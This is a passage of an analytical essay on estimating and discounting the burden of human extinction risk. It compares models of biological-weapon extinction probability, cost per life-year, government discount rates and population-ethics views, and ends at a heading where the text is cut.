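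Adding pandemics to a list of future burdens carries little risk of double counting, because *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, the GBD forecast, lists new pandemics among the threats it leaves out. But an entry of 109 million DALYs would cover only natural outbreaks of two kinds of virus. Madhav and colleagues exclude laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, which is one reason they call their figure a lower bound.

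### Three routes to a probability of extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the chance that biological weapons or engineered pathogens would cause human extinction, and what it would cost to reduce that chance. They used three models because they did not trust any one of them, and they described the results as rough orders of magnitude.

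Model 1 is an informal survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these figures as the top and bottom of their range, so the bottom is an estimate for natural pandemics rather than a cautious estimate of the danger from weapons.

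Model 2 is a chain that starts from laboratory accidents:

1. An accident in US research on dangerous pathogens starts a global pandemic with an annual probability of 0.002% to 0.1%, according to a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
2. Deliberate misuse is about as likely as an accident, which doubles the figure.
3. The United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind, which multiplies it by four.
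4. One in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics leads to extinction or a permanent collapse.

The first three steps give a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. The fourth reduces this to an annual extinction risk between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that the 1-in-10,000 step is "somewhat arbitrary" and also call it excessively conservative, but they have no data to support either description. The final risk estimate is directly proportional to this number, so using 1 in 100 would make it 100 times higher, and using 1 in a million would make it 100 times lower. This 10,000-fold spread is wider than the fiftyfold range of accident estimates in Gryphon's detailed study.

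Model 3 extrapolates from the sizes of past attacks and wars. If they follow a power law with exponent a, then

share of events that kill at least x people = x^(−a)

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research put the exponent a at about 0.5, which implies that 14 in a million attacks would kill 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale leads to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, the exponent is 0.41, so about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill 5 billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and again a 10% chance that extinction follows, which gives an annual extinction risk of 0.5 in a million.

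The terrorism estimate assumes one attack a year that kills at least one person, which is doubtful. In the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. Using one deadly attack in 42 years would cut the estimate by a factor of 42. The estimate is also sensitive to the exponent because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills 5 billion people nine times less likely.

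The estimates could also be too low. Models 2 and 3 rely on past conditions, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect biotechnology to make dangerous pathogens easier to build. They also argue that doubt about a very low estimate should raise it. Suppose an analyst assigns a 99% probability to a risk of 0.01% per century and a 1% probability to the survey's figure of 2%. The weighted average is about 0.03%, about three times the lower estimate.

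People alive in 2026 would lose 459 billion DALYs in an extinction. Counting only their losses, the survey's estimate of 2% per century amounts to 93 million DALYs a year, about the same as diabetes. The laboratory chain gives between 7,000 and 370,000 DALYs a year, and the power law gives between 230,000 and 640,000. On either of those two models, the expected burden of extinction by biological weapons would be less than 1% of that of diabetes.

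### From a probability to a cost per life-year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate the cost of saving one year of life as

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of a programme, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes.

The programme would bring human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that a century of the programme would cost $250 billion, and assume it would also cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%. Because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences, they assume it would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, though no study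 supports that figure.

For L they include future generations. A population of 10 billion that survived for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, would live 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which they round to 10^16. (The philosopher David Thorstad objects that other dangers would probably end humanity long before then.) With the survey's 2%, the cost is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

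The next table compares this with their discounted results and with a version that counts only the 7 billion people alive in 2017, at 50 life-years each.

| Model | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year with future generations | Discounted at 5% | Only the 7 billion then alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05%–2% | $0.125–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 | $3,600–$143,000 |
| Laboratory chain | 0.00016%–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million | $890,000–$45 million |
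| Power law | 0.005%–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 | $510,000–$1.4 million |

Every model makes the programme look highly cost-effective when future generations are included. Rich countries typically accept costs of up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. After discounting, only the survey model is still within that limit, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary health care is better value under the other two. The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is also within the limit, at $3,600, if future generations are left out and no discounting is applied, but its figure for natural pandemics is $143,000.

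The paper argues that preventing extinction is a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small attacks. Preventing attacks that kill up to ten people costs $25 million to $250 million per life-year saved, because the programme is expensive and the attacks kill so few. Preventing extinction costs less than that in every discounted case. But preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs only $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, while the laboratory chain model puts the cost of preventing extinction at up to $16 million, so the paper's conclusion fails at the pessimistic end of that model.

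Discounting at 1% instead of 5% changes the survey range surprisingly little, to between $770 and $30,000, apparently because Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount the programme's costs as well as its benefits. Their figures can be closely reproduced by spreading the $250 billion evenly over the century and discounting it, while treating the whole century's extinction risk as if it fell today. If the risk were also spread over the century, the survey range at 5% would be about $6,300 to $250,000, and its upper part would no longer meet the $100,000 standard.

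They also state that the programme is worthwhile in the near term if the annual risk is above 1 in 10,000. Their own table implies a much lower threshold. Even at the bottom of the survey range, a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, the programme costs $52,000 per life-year at a 5% discount rate. The cost would reach $100,000 per life-year at an annual risk of about 1 in 380,000.

### The catastrophes missing from the comparison

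Millett and Snyder-Beattie sort biological threats into six categories but estimate costs for only four. They leave out crises and global catastrophes, so their comparison has nothing between an attack that kills 100,000 people and one that kills everybody. COVID-19, the 1918 pandemic, and the events that cause nearly all the deaths in the simulations fall in that gap.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count only deaths from extinction, which omits most of the expected deaths in their laboratory estimate. Gryphon estimated that an escaped influenza virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. At an annual probability of 0.016% to 0.8%, that is 640 to 640,000 expected deaths a year. With a 1-in-10,000 chance that such a pandemic causes extinction, and a population of 7 billion, extinction accounts for about 110 to 5,600 expected deaths a year. At the upper end, the omitted pandemics would cause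 more than 100 times as many expected deaths as extinction.

The 2008 survey can fill this gap too, because it also asked about pandemics that kill more than a billion people. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports median probabilities of 10% for an engineered pandemic of that size before 2100 and 5% for a natural one. Subtracting the extinction forecasts from these medians gives the probabilities below for pandemics that leave survivors. The life-year estimates assume 50 years lost per death and, for pandemics with survivors, the minimum toll of a billion deaths.

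| Pandemic before 2100 | Probability | Life-years lost if it happens (billions) | Expected life-years lost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, over a billion deaths, with survivors | 8% | 50 | 4.0 |
| Natural, over a billion deaths, with survivors | 4.95% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Engineered, extinction | 2% | 350 | 7.0 |
| Natural, extinction | 0.05% | 350 | 0.2 |

Even at the minimum death toll, disasters with survivors cause almost as large an expected loss as extinction. If they killed 2 billion people on average, they would cause nearly twice as much. Preventing them costs about $190 per life-year saved if the programme reduces the risk by 20%, and about $3,900 if it reduces the risk by 1%. The lower reduction seems more plausible for a designed pathogen and the higher one for a natural outbreak.

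The programme can also be assessed on natural pandemics alone. It costs $2.5 billion a year, and on the World Bank's assumption it would remove 20% of Grilo's 68.2 million DALYs, or 13.6 million, for $183 each. This is about a twentieth of the lowest estimate for preventing extinction when only people alive in 2017 are counted, and far below the $100,000 standard. A government could therefore justify the programme without putting any probability on extinction. If future generations count in full, preventing extinction becomes the cheaper of the two under the survey and power-law models.

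The $183 estimate depends heavily on the assumption that better health systems would prevent 20% of pandemic deaths. Grilo combines this figure with a second study, which implies a much smaller reduction per dollar, and arrives at about $420 per DALY. By the same calculation, the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell avert a DALY for about $100. A commenter on Grilo's post described the figures for risk reduction as "basically made up", and Grilo replied that they were probably optimistic. If better health systems prevented only 2% of pandemic deaths, the cost per DALY would rise from $183 to $1,830, which is still cheap by the standards of rich countries but about 18 times the cost for GiveWell's top charities.

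## Choosing a discount rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the weight of a cost or benefit for each year of delay. In an estimate of catastrophic risk, the analyst can discount for both the time until the event, which may be decades away, and the decades after it that the victims would otherwise have lived. At 3%, discounting for both reduces the estimated loss from an extinction in 2056 by about four fifths.

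### Four reasons for discounting

The simplest reason to discount future harm is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. Most people would rather have a good thing now than later, even if nothing else changes. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. No government plans with a rate that high, which would give a catastrophe 30 years away about one five-thousandth of the weight of the same catastrophe today.

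Rising incomes are a better reason to discount. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people will have twice as much in 35 years, and an extra £100 will do less for them than it would for people today. A research project also has to do better than whatever else the same money could have earned, which is its opportunity cost. Finally, the benefit may never arrive, because a disaster could kill the people it was meant for or make the project useless.

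The Ramsey rule combines impatience and rising incomes:

r = δ + μg

Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The last term, μ, is the number that Jones calls risk aversion. When μ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them. The UK Treasury adds an allowance for catastrophic risk. In HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), published in February, the sum is

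0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

An alternative is to base the rate on opportunity cost, using the return investors earn instead of adding up reasons to discount. The two methods can give very different answers, but in the UK they are currently close. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the Treasury, estimates 1.875% from an updated Ramsey rule and slightly over 2% from inflation-linked government bonds, both before any allowance for a project's own risk.

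The growth term reflects the fact that an extra £100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. An extra year of life matters no less to the rich person, so HM Treasury removed the term for effects on health and life, which left 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. The 0.5% is δ, the allowance for impatience, which is also hard to defend when the people who wait are not the people who benefit. For projects lasting more than 50 years, HM Treasury asks analysts to repeat the calculation with δ at zero.

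The remaining component of the discount rate, the allowance for catastrophe, needs care when estimating catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom point out that the Treasury's 1% allowance combines existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unstated proportions. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. An analyst who has already multiplied each future year's loss by the chance that people survive until then should leave extinction out of the discount rate, because including it would reduce the total twice for the same risk.

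### Discounting the years lost

In early rounds of GBD, researchers discounted life-years at 3%. They generally also weighted life-years by age, so that a year lived at 25 counted for more than twice as much as a year lived at 5 or at 70. They dropped both practices in GBD 2010, and since then a healthy year has counted the same regardless of age or how far in the future it falls.

To discount the years that a death costs, an analyst can use

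discounted years = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

where L is the number of years lost. At 3%, the 55 years that an average person would lose in an extinction become (1 − e^(−1.65)) / 0.03 = 27. An ordinary death that costs 30 years falls only to 20, because fewer of the lost years are far away.

Applying the formula to the average loss of 55 years slightly overstates the result, because discounting reduces young people's longer losses by a larger share. Applying it to each age band separately gives 25.6 years per person, which reduces the burden of extinction from 459 billion DALYs to 213 billion.

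The next table compares the burden of the baseline extinction risk, 5% over a century, with that of heart disease, in millions of DALYs a year. We assume that all of heart disease's burden comes from deaths that each come 20 years early, which is only roughly true.

| Discount rate on life-years | Extinction risk | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 236 | 193 |
| 1.5% | 154 | 167 |
| 3% | 109 | 145 |

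Even a 1.5% discount rate is enough to put heart disease ahead of extinction. Anyone who cares less about distant years should accept this result, because extinction would destroy many more of those years per death than heart disease does.

A common error is to discount only one side of the comparison. An analyst who discounts the extinction risk at 3% but copies heart disease from the current GBD tables compares 109 million life-years with 193 million. Heart disease then looks 77% larger, but it is 33% larger when both are discounted. The opposite error is to compare an undiscounted extinction risk with a discounted disease figure from an early GBD round. With the table's numbers, the extinction risk then looks 63% larger (236 million against 145 million), but it is 22% larger when neither is discounted. Because GBD now publishes undiscounted figures, the safest choice for a ranked list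 is to leave life-years undiscounted on both sides.

### Discounting the date of the event

A catastrophe 30 years away keeps 41% of its weight at a 3% discount rate (1/1.03^30) and 13% at 7%. If the analyst also discounts the life-years lost, an extinction in 2056 counts as 0.412 × 213 billion = 88 billion DALYs at 3%.

Comparing that figure with this year's heart disease deaths would understate the catastrophe's relative importance, because heart disease will still be killing people in 2056 and research that starts now may take decades to save anyone from it. Deaths in the same year get the same discount whatever their cause, so the date affects the ranking only when two burdens fall at different times.

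The next table shows how much this can matter. It adds up each burden from 2026 to 2125, discounts each year's total back to 2026, and leaves the years lost per death undiscounted. Heart disease stays at 193 million DALYs a year throughout. The extinction risk is 5% in both scenarios but falls in a different fifteen-year period in each. The entries are in billions of DALYs.

| | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
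|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, all in 2030–2044 | 23.0 | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| Extinction risk, all in 2111–2125 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease, every year | 19.3 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

With no discounting, the expected burden of the early AI risk is 1.2 times that of heart disease. The ratio rises to 2.7 at a 3% discount rate and to almost four at 7%, because most of the heart disease deaths come later than the AI risk. A high discount rate therefore moves AI up the list of research priorities for someone who expects the risk within twenty years, but far down the list for someone who expects it next century.

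Comparing benefits with money is different because the funder pays now and all the benefits come later. Every increase in the discount rate therefore makes prevention look more expensive, as it did in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's discounted results.

### The rates governments use

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guide to regulatory analysis, US agencies use a discount rate of 3% to reflect effects on consumption and 7% to reflect effects on investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced that version with the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell summarises the main change as a new default rate of 2% and the end of the 7% rate. The 2023 version also set lower rates for distant effects, falling to 1.1% by 2164, according to the official announcement hosted by the American Economic Association.

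The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but lasted less than a year. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and OMB reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Agencies must again use both 3% and 7%. The government uses only 7% to tally the costs and savings of deregulation, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains. At that rate, a cost of $200 million a year continuing forever has a present value of $2.9 billion, which is less than the undiscounted cost of 15 years.

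Another guide, Circular A-94, is more relevant to research funding because it covers federal spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version, which has a base rate of 7%. OMB sets separate rates each year, most recently in March 2026, for use only in cost-effectiveness analysis and a few related cases (OMB, 2026).

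The University of York (2026) reports that the UK government, by contrast, has lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, and that ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom also advised the Treasury to end the separate 1.5% rate for health. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury revised its guidance on 28 October, so an analyst preparing a UK appraisal should check the health rate in the current version.

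British discount rates fall over long horizons because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for the next century. A benefit 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight at a 1% rate and 0.8% at a 5% rate, for an average of 19%. A constant rate of about 1.7% would give the same average weight. This rate is well below the 3% midpoint because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average.

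Freeman and Groom tested this reasoning on UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small to justify much of a decline in the discount rate, but the possibility that growth settles at a permanently lower level justified a decline of about 0.75 percentage points over a century. For periods beyond 125 years, they would have analysts calculate the effects on welfare directly instead of using standard discount rates, because tiny changes in the assumptions greatly change the result.

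Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for projects that pay off when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. Most public projects do best when the economy does well, so their benefits arrive when people need them least. The 3% headline rate includes an extra percentage point to account for this. For projects that work like insurance, Freeman and Groom would remove that point and subtract another 0.5 points, which gives a rate of 1.5%.

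| Schedule | Weight after 30 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 13% | 0.1% |
| US, 3% | 41% | 5% |
| US, 2023 version (withdrawn) | 55% | at least 14% |
| UK standard, February 2026 | 36% | 5% |
| UK health, February 2026 | 64% | 28% |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 41% | 8% |
| Freeman and Groom, insurance | 64% | 34% |

Harm 30 years from now gets about five times as much weight at the lowest discount rate as at the highest. For harm a century from now, the ratio is about 300, so an estimate of a distant catastrophe's cost means little unless the analyst states the rate.

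### Whether lives should lose value with time

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argued against discounting lives in his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). At 5% a year, he argues, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. His arithmetic is right, since at that rate one life in 1492 equals about 200 billion lives in 2026.

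The example works equally well for future lives, so HM Treasury's advice not to discount events that have already happened doesn't resolve the problem. At 5%, one person alive now outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Lower rates give less extreme but still absurd results. Over the same 534 years, one life equals about 7 million at 3% and 2,800 at 1.5%. The example is a strong objection to applying any constant rate to lives over many centuries. It is a weaker objection to discounting the 55 years of life that a victim of a catastrophe might lose, because a 1.5% rate reduces the total by only about a third.

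The main argument for discounting future life-years is that health and money should be treated consistently. Suppose £1 million saves 100 life-years today, at £10,000 each. If the funder invests the money at 3% for 30 years, it grows to £2.43 million and saves 243 life-years at the same price. A funder who gives future life-years full weight should therefore wait. The same reasoning will apply in 30 years, so the funder should never spend anything. Discounting life-years at 3% removes the problem, because 243 life-years in 30 years then count as 100 today.

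This argument assumes that people can exchange health for money at a fixed price. Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, objects that people can't save or trade health as they can money. Holmes adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health later, which is the opposite of impatience.

As a compromise, Freeman and Groom would convert health into money in each future year, let the value of a life-year rise as incomes grow, and then discount everything at one rate. If the value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a life-year 30 years away keeps about 75% of its weight, compared with 41% if its value stayed fixed. Using the same rate for health and costs therefore does not require giving future lives little weight. But the incentive to wait returns unless the cost of saving a life-year also rises by about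 2% a year.

A funder who waits and invests until 2056 will have more than twice as much money, but it will buy no protection against a disaster in 2040. The consistency argument is therefore much stronger for routine health care, where the opportunity to save lives will still exist in 30 years, than for research with a deadline. Whether to count people who are not yet born is a separate question from which discount rate to use.

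### The Paradox of Doom

Awkwardly, discounting for the chance that nobody will be there means that a greater risk of extinction gives the future less weight, and so seems to leave less reason to protect it. A UK government policy paper on the Green Book review notes part of this effect, that a high allowance for catastrophe implies consuming more in the near term.

Growiec and Prettner work the problem out in a model with two risks. Each year everyone dies together with probability M, and if that does not happen, each person dies of ordinary causes with probability m. People have no other reason to discount. For someone who cares only about themselves, the two risks are interchangeable, and the weight on next year is

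(1 − M) × (1 − m)

If births keep the population constant, an altruist who cares equally about their descendants gives next year a weight of 1 − M, where M is the annual risk of extinction. Ordinary deaths don't lower this weight because children replace the people who die, whereas extinction leaves nobody to replace its victims. A selfish person discounts for both risks. With an ordinary death risk of 1.25% a year, raising M from 0.05% to 1% increases the selfish person's discount rate from 1.3% to 2.2%, while the altruist's rate becomes twenty times as high, rising from 0.05% to 1%.

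Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a higher extinction risk become more impatient and less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that would reduce the risk. They suggest this as one explanation for weak action on climate change, pandemics and AI. In their model, the effect depends on the risk people believe they face, whether or not they are right. The one exception they allow is that people may still support a measure they expect to lower the risk.

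For a public funder, that exception covers nearly every case that matters, since lowering the risk is the purpose of the research. The model derives discount rates but does not include a decision about how much to spend on prevention. Adding one changes the conclusion. Suppose all other reasons for discounting come to 1.5% a year. The discounted value of the future, measured in years at today's level of welfare, is then roughly

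1 / (1.5% + M)

At an annual extinction risk of 0.05%, the future is worth about 65 years. At 1%, it is worth 40 years, so preventing a given chance of extinction is worth 38% less. But there is also twenty times as much risk to remove, so a programme that eliminates one hundredth of this year's risk has about 12 times the benefit at the higher risk.

The paradox can return when the risk is extreme. If a programme permanently lowers the annual risk by one hundredth of its level, its benefit grows as that risk rises to 1.5%, then shrinks as the risk rises further. A constant annual risk of 1.5% means a 78% chance of extinction within a century, which is far above most forecasts of extinction from AI.

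Changes in mood also affect public funders less than they affect individuals. Officials set the discount rate in advance, and HM Treasury's 1% allowance for catastrophe did not change with each new forecast. Voters might still become more short-sighted as they hear more about extinction and press governments to spend less on the future. Growiec and Prettner provide no data on whether people react this way.

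The risk of extinction lowers the expected benefit of slow projects that leave that risk unchanged. If the annual risk is 1%, there is a 26% chance that extinction will come before a heart disease prevention programme that takes 30 years to produce results. Research on the catastrophe itself could also come too late, so a funder who believes the annual risk is high should put more weight on work that could produce results within a few years.

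## Deciding how many future generations to count

GBD counts the years lost by people who have died, but not the lives of children they would have had. Extinction would prevent all later lives, and including them can make the estimated loss more than 20,000 times larger.

### Adding future lives to the total

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) made one of the first formal estimates of this kind, for asteroids. Matheny assumed the same long future that Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used, with 1.6 × 10^16 life-years at stake.

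The probability that an asteroid will kill everyone is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million over a century. Halving the risk over a century saves an expected 0.5 × 10^-6 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 billion life-years. If a system to find and deflect asteroids costs $20 billion, the cost is $2.50 per life-year. If we count only the 459 billion years that people alive in 2026 would lose, the cost is about $87,000 per life-year.

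The choice matters just as much on a ranked list. Asteroids have an expected burden of 100 million DALYs a year, more than diabetes, if 10^16 life-years are at stake, but only about 4,600 if the estimate counts only living people.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count the future lives that extinction would prevent, and no measurement can settle the dispute. On the total view, a good life adds the same value whenever it is lived, so preventing a future person's existence is a loss like any other. Person-affecting views count only people who exist or will exist whatever we do. These views include victims of a 2080 catastrophe who were not yet born in 2026, but give no weight to the generations whose existence extinction would prevent.

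*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates the loss to living people at 247 billion life-years, by subtracting their average age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. This estimate is too low even with ordinary death rates, because people who have reached 38 live to an older age on average than newborns. The Global Burden of Disease standard life table raises the figure further, to 459 billion.

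Middle views give future people some weight, but less than the total view does. An analyst might count only the next century, or multiply all later lives by a fraction. The table applies several choices to the baseline risk of 5% over a century.

| Life-years counted | Loss if extinction happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | 459 billion | 236 million |
| Everyone over the next 100 years, at 10 billion people | 1 trillion | 513 million |
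| Living people, plus later lives at one-thousandth weight | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 billion |
| 10 billion people for a million years | 10,000 trillion | 5.1 trillion |

Even if each future life gets one-thousandth the weight of a present life, the expected loss is nearly twice the world's disease burden. The weight would have to fall to about 1 in 22,000 for future lives together to count no more than the people now alive. Limiting the number of generations therefore reduces the total much more than modestly lowering the weight does.

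Other middle views give extra lives less value when many people have already lived, or judge a population by its average wellbeing. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) cites work showing that such views often agree with the total view in practice, as long as the decision leaves enough other lives unaffected.

If 10^16 life-years are at stake, the total view has the awkward consequence that the deaths of all 8.3 billion people now alive make up about 0.005% of the harm. Person-affecting views avoid that result, but Ord (2020) objects in *Population ethics and existential risk* that they cannot easily explain why we should avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable. The total view also requires a judgement about how good future lives will be. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*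 that even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before weighing it against other priorities.

### How long humanity can expect to last

Anyone who counts future lives must estimate how many there will be if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Other dangers would remain, which lowers the expected number of lives saved by avoiding this one.

Suppose the annual hazard is h in every year, from all causes together, and let S be the number of further years humanity can expect. People survive this year with probability 1 − h. If they do, they gain the year itself and can then expect S more:

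S = (1 − h) × (1 + S)

Solving this gives S = (1 − h) / h, or roughly 1/h. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive about another 1,000 years.

If a programme removes all of this year's risk but none of the risk in later years, people are certain to survive this year and can then expect S more years. Their expected survival therefore rises from S to 1 + S, a gain of exactly one year whatever the value of h.

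| Annual hazard | Expected survival (years) | Gain from removing one year's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 1 year |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 year |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 1 year |

When the yearly risk of extinction is higher, the programme is more likely to save humanity this year, but humanity can expect less time afterwards. These two effects cancel, so the programme's value does not depend on the level of risk. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) introduced a model with this property and described the resulting value as large but not overwhelming.

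An analyst who counts all future lives and assumes a constant hazard will get the same burden for extinction from all causes whether the hazard is 1% or one in a billion, so the total does not measure how dangerous the world is. That burden is 8.3 billion DALYs a year, which equals one more year of life for the whole population and is about three times the world's annual disease burden.

Each cause's entry is that total multiplied by the cause's share of the hazard. If AI accounts for a quarter of the hazard, its entry is 2.1 billion DALYs a year. Asteroids, with a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, would make up a tiny share of a total hazard of 5% a century, so their entry falls from 100 million DALYs to about 160,000.

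### Thorstad's objections to 10^16

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. The first objection concerns cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any point over a very long period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. His estimate also uses the figure 10^16, but for lives rather than life-years, assuming a billion people alive at a time for a billion years.

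That calculation works only if the small reduction in risk gives humanity an equal chance of surviving the whole billion years. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires the risk in each century to be below about two in a million. Thorstad compares this with common estimates of 15% to 20% for the present century, which are roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety, most of which would have to come from generations that people today cannot control.

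Matheny's figure has the same weakness. If the risk of extinction is a constant 5% a century, humanity's expected survival is about 1,950 years, and its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^223. With 10 billion people, the expected future is then 1.95 × 10^13 life-years instead of 10^16, and halving the asteroid risk would cost about $2,050 per life-year instead of $2.50.

Background risk is the second objection. A programme against biological weapons leaves AI, nuclear war and every other danger in place, so the people it saves may die in a different catastrophe soon afterwards. If b is this century's biological risk and r is the total risk in each century, lowering b by 1% gains

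(0.01 × b / r) × 10^12 life-years

where 10^12 is a century of life for 10 billion people. The table applies this formula to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme. The entries are costs per life-year.

| Source of the biological risk | With 10^16 life-years | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $25–$500 | $250–$10,000 |
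| Laboratory chain | $31–$1,600 | $3,100–$156,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $36,000–$100,000 |

(In the 1% column, the survey's highest biological risk is capped at 1%, because one risk cannot exceed the total. Thorstad gives only $1,000 as the top survey cost at 20%, after entering the bottom of the survey range as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.)

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Only the most favourable survey estimate still gives a lower cost, and only if the total risk is low. Many of the other costs remain within the $100,000 per life-year that rich countries are willing to pay, so the objection weakens the claim that extinction prevention is the best use of money more than the claim that it is worth funding.

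Even a permanent reduction in extinction risk can have modest value. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) considers an action that cuts the risk by 10% in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% a century, the action is worth five-ninths as much as a century of human life. People who argue that extinction is very likely may therefore weaken the case for preventing it, unless they also argue that the danger will pass.

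Thorstad's third objection concerns the size of future populations. It does not depend on later risk, and it leads to a separate dispute about how populations recover from disasters.

### Halving the risk for a century

A simulation published in December 2025 produces the constant-hazard result on a large scale. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025) estimate the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risks from 2026 to 2125. They assume that the risks then return to their old level, that the population stays at 8.4 billion, and that humanity would die out within 1.6 million years in any case. They don't discount future lives in their main results.

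Published expert guesses suggest that the annual risk is plausibly between 0.07% and 1.5%, or 7% to 77% over a century. Across that range, halving the risk adds 35.24 to 49.08 years to humanity's expected survival. Multiplying by the population gives 296 to 412 billion life-years.

The one-year rule predicts nearly the same answer. Removing half the risk in each of 100 years should gain about 50 years, less a correction because humanity may not reach the later years of the programme. The full expression is

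gain = [1 − (1 − h/2)^100] / h

which gives 49.1 years at the low end of the risk range and 35.5 at the high end. The results are stable because of the constant hazard, so their stability is no evidence that the true benefit is known to within 40%. By comparison, counting only people alive when the catastrophe strikes, the same programme would save about 16 billion life-years at the low end and 115 billion at the high end.

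Tseng and colleagues were surprised that the gain barely changed when they shortened the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000. At the risks they consider plausible, humanity can expect to last only about 70 to 1,400 years, so almost none of the benefit falls after year 10,000. They find that the gain depends much more on how far the programme cuts the risk, with large differences between cuts of 25%, 50% and 75%.

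Their results for very low risks are less reliable, because they calculate average survival only for futures in which extinction happens within 1.6 million years. As the risk approaches zero, their formula still gives a gain of about 25 years. Without that condition, an annual risk of one in a billion gives a gain of only about a month.

The discounting test fails. Any rate above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits at some risk levels, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to the long horizon and their adjustment for it. A programme that only lowers risk cannot have a negative benefit at a positive discount rate, so these results reflect a flaw in the method. If we instead add a 3% discount rate to the constant-hazard model, the gain falls to between 0.4 and 4.3 years and again depends heavily on the level of risk.

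Tseng and colleagues also report that the benefit rises with natural background risk, whereas the constant-hazard model predicts that it falls. They give the monetary total as $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one passage and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another, but their stated income of $13,138 per person implies about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion. The life-year results for the plausible range are safer to use than any of these monetary totals.

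### If the danger passes

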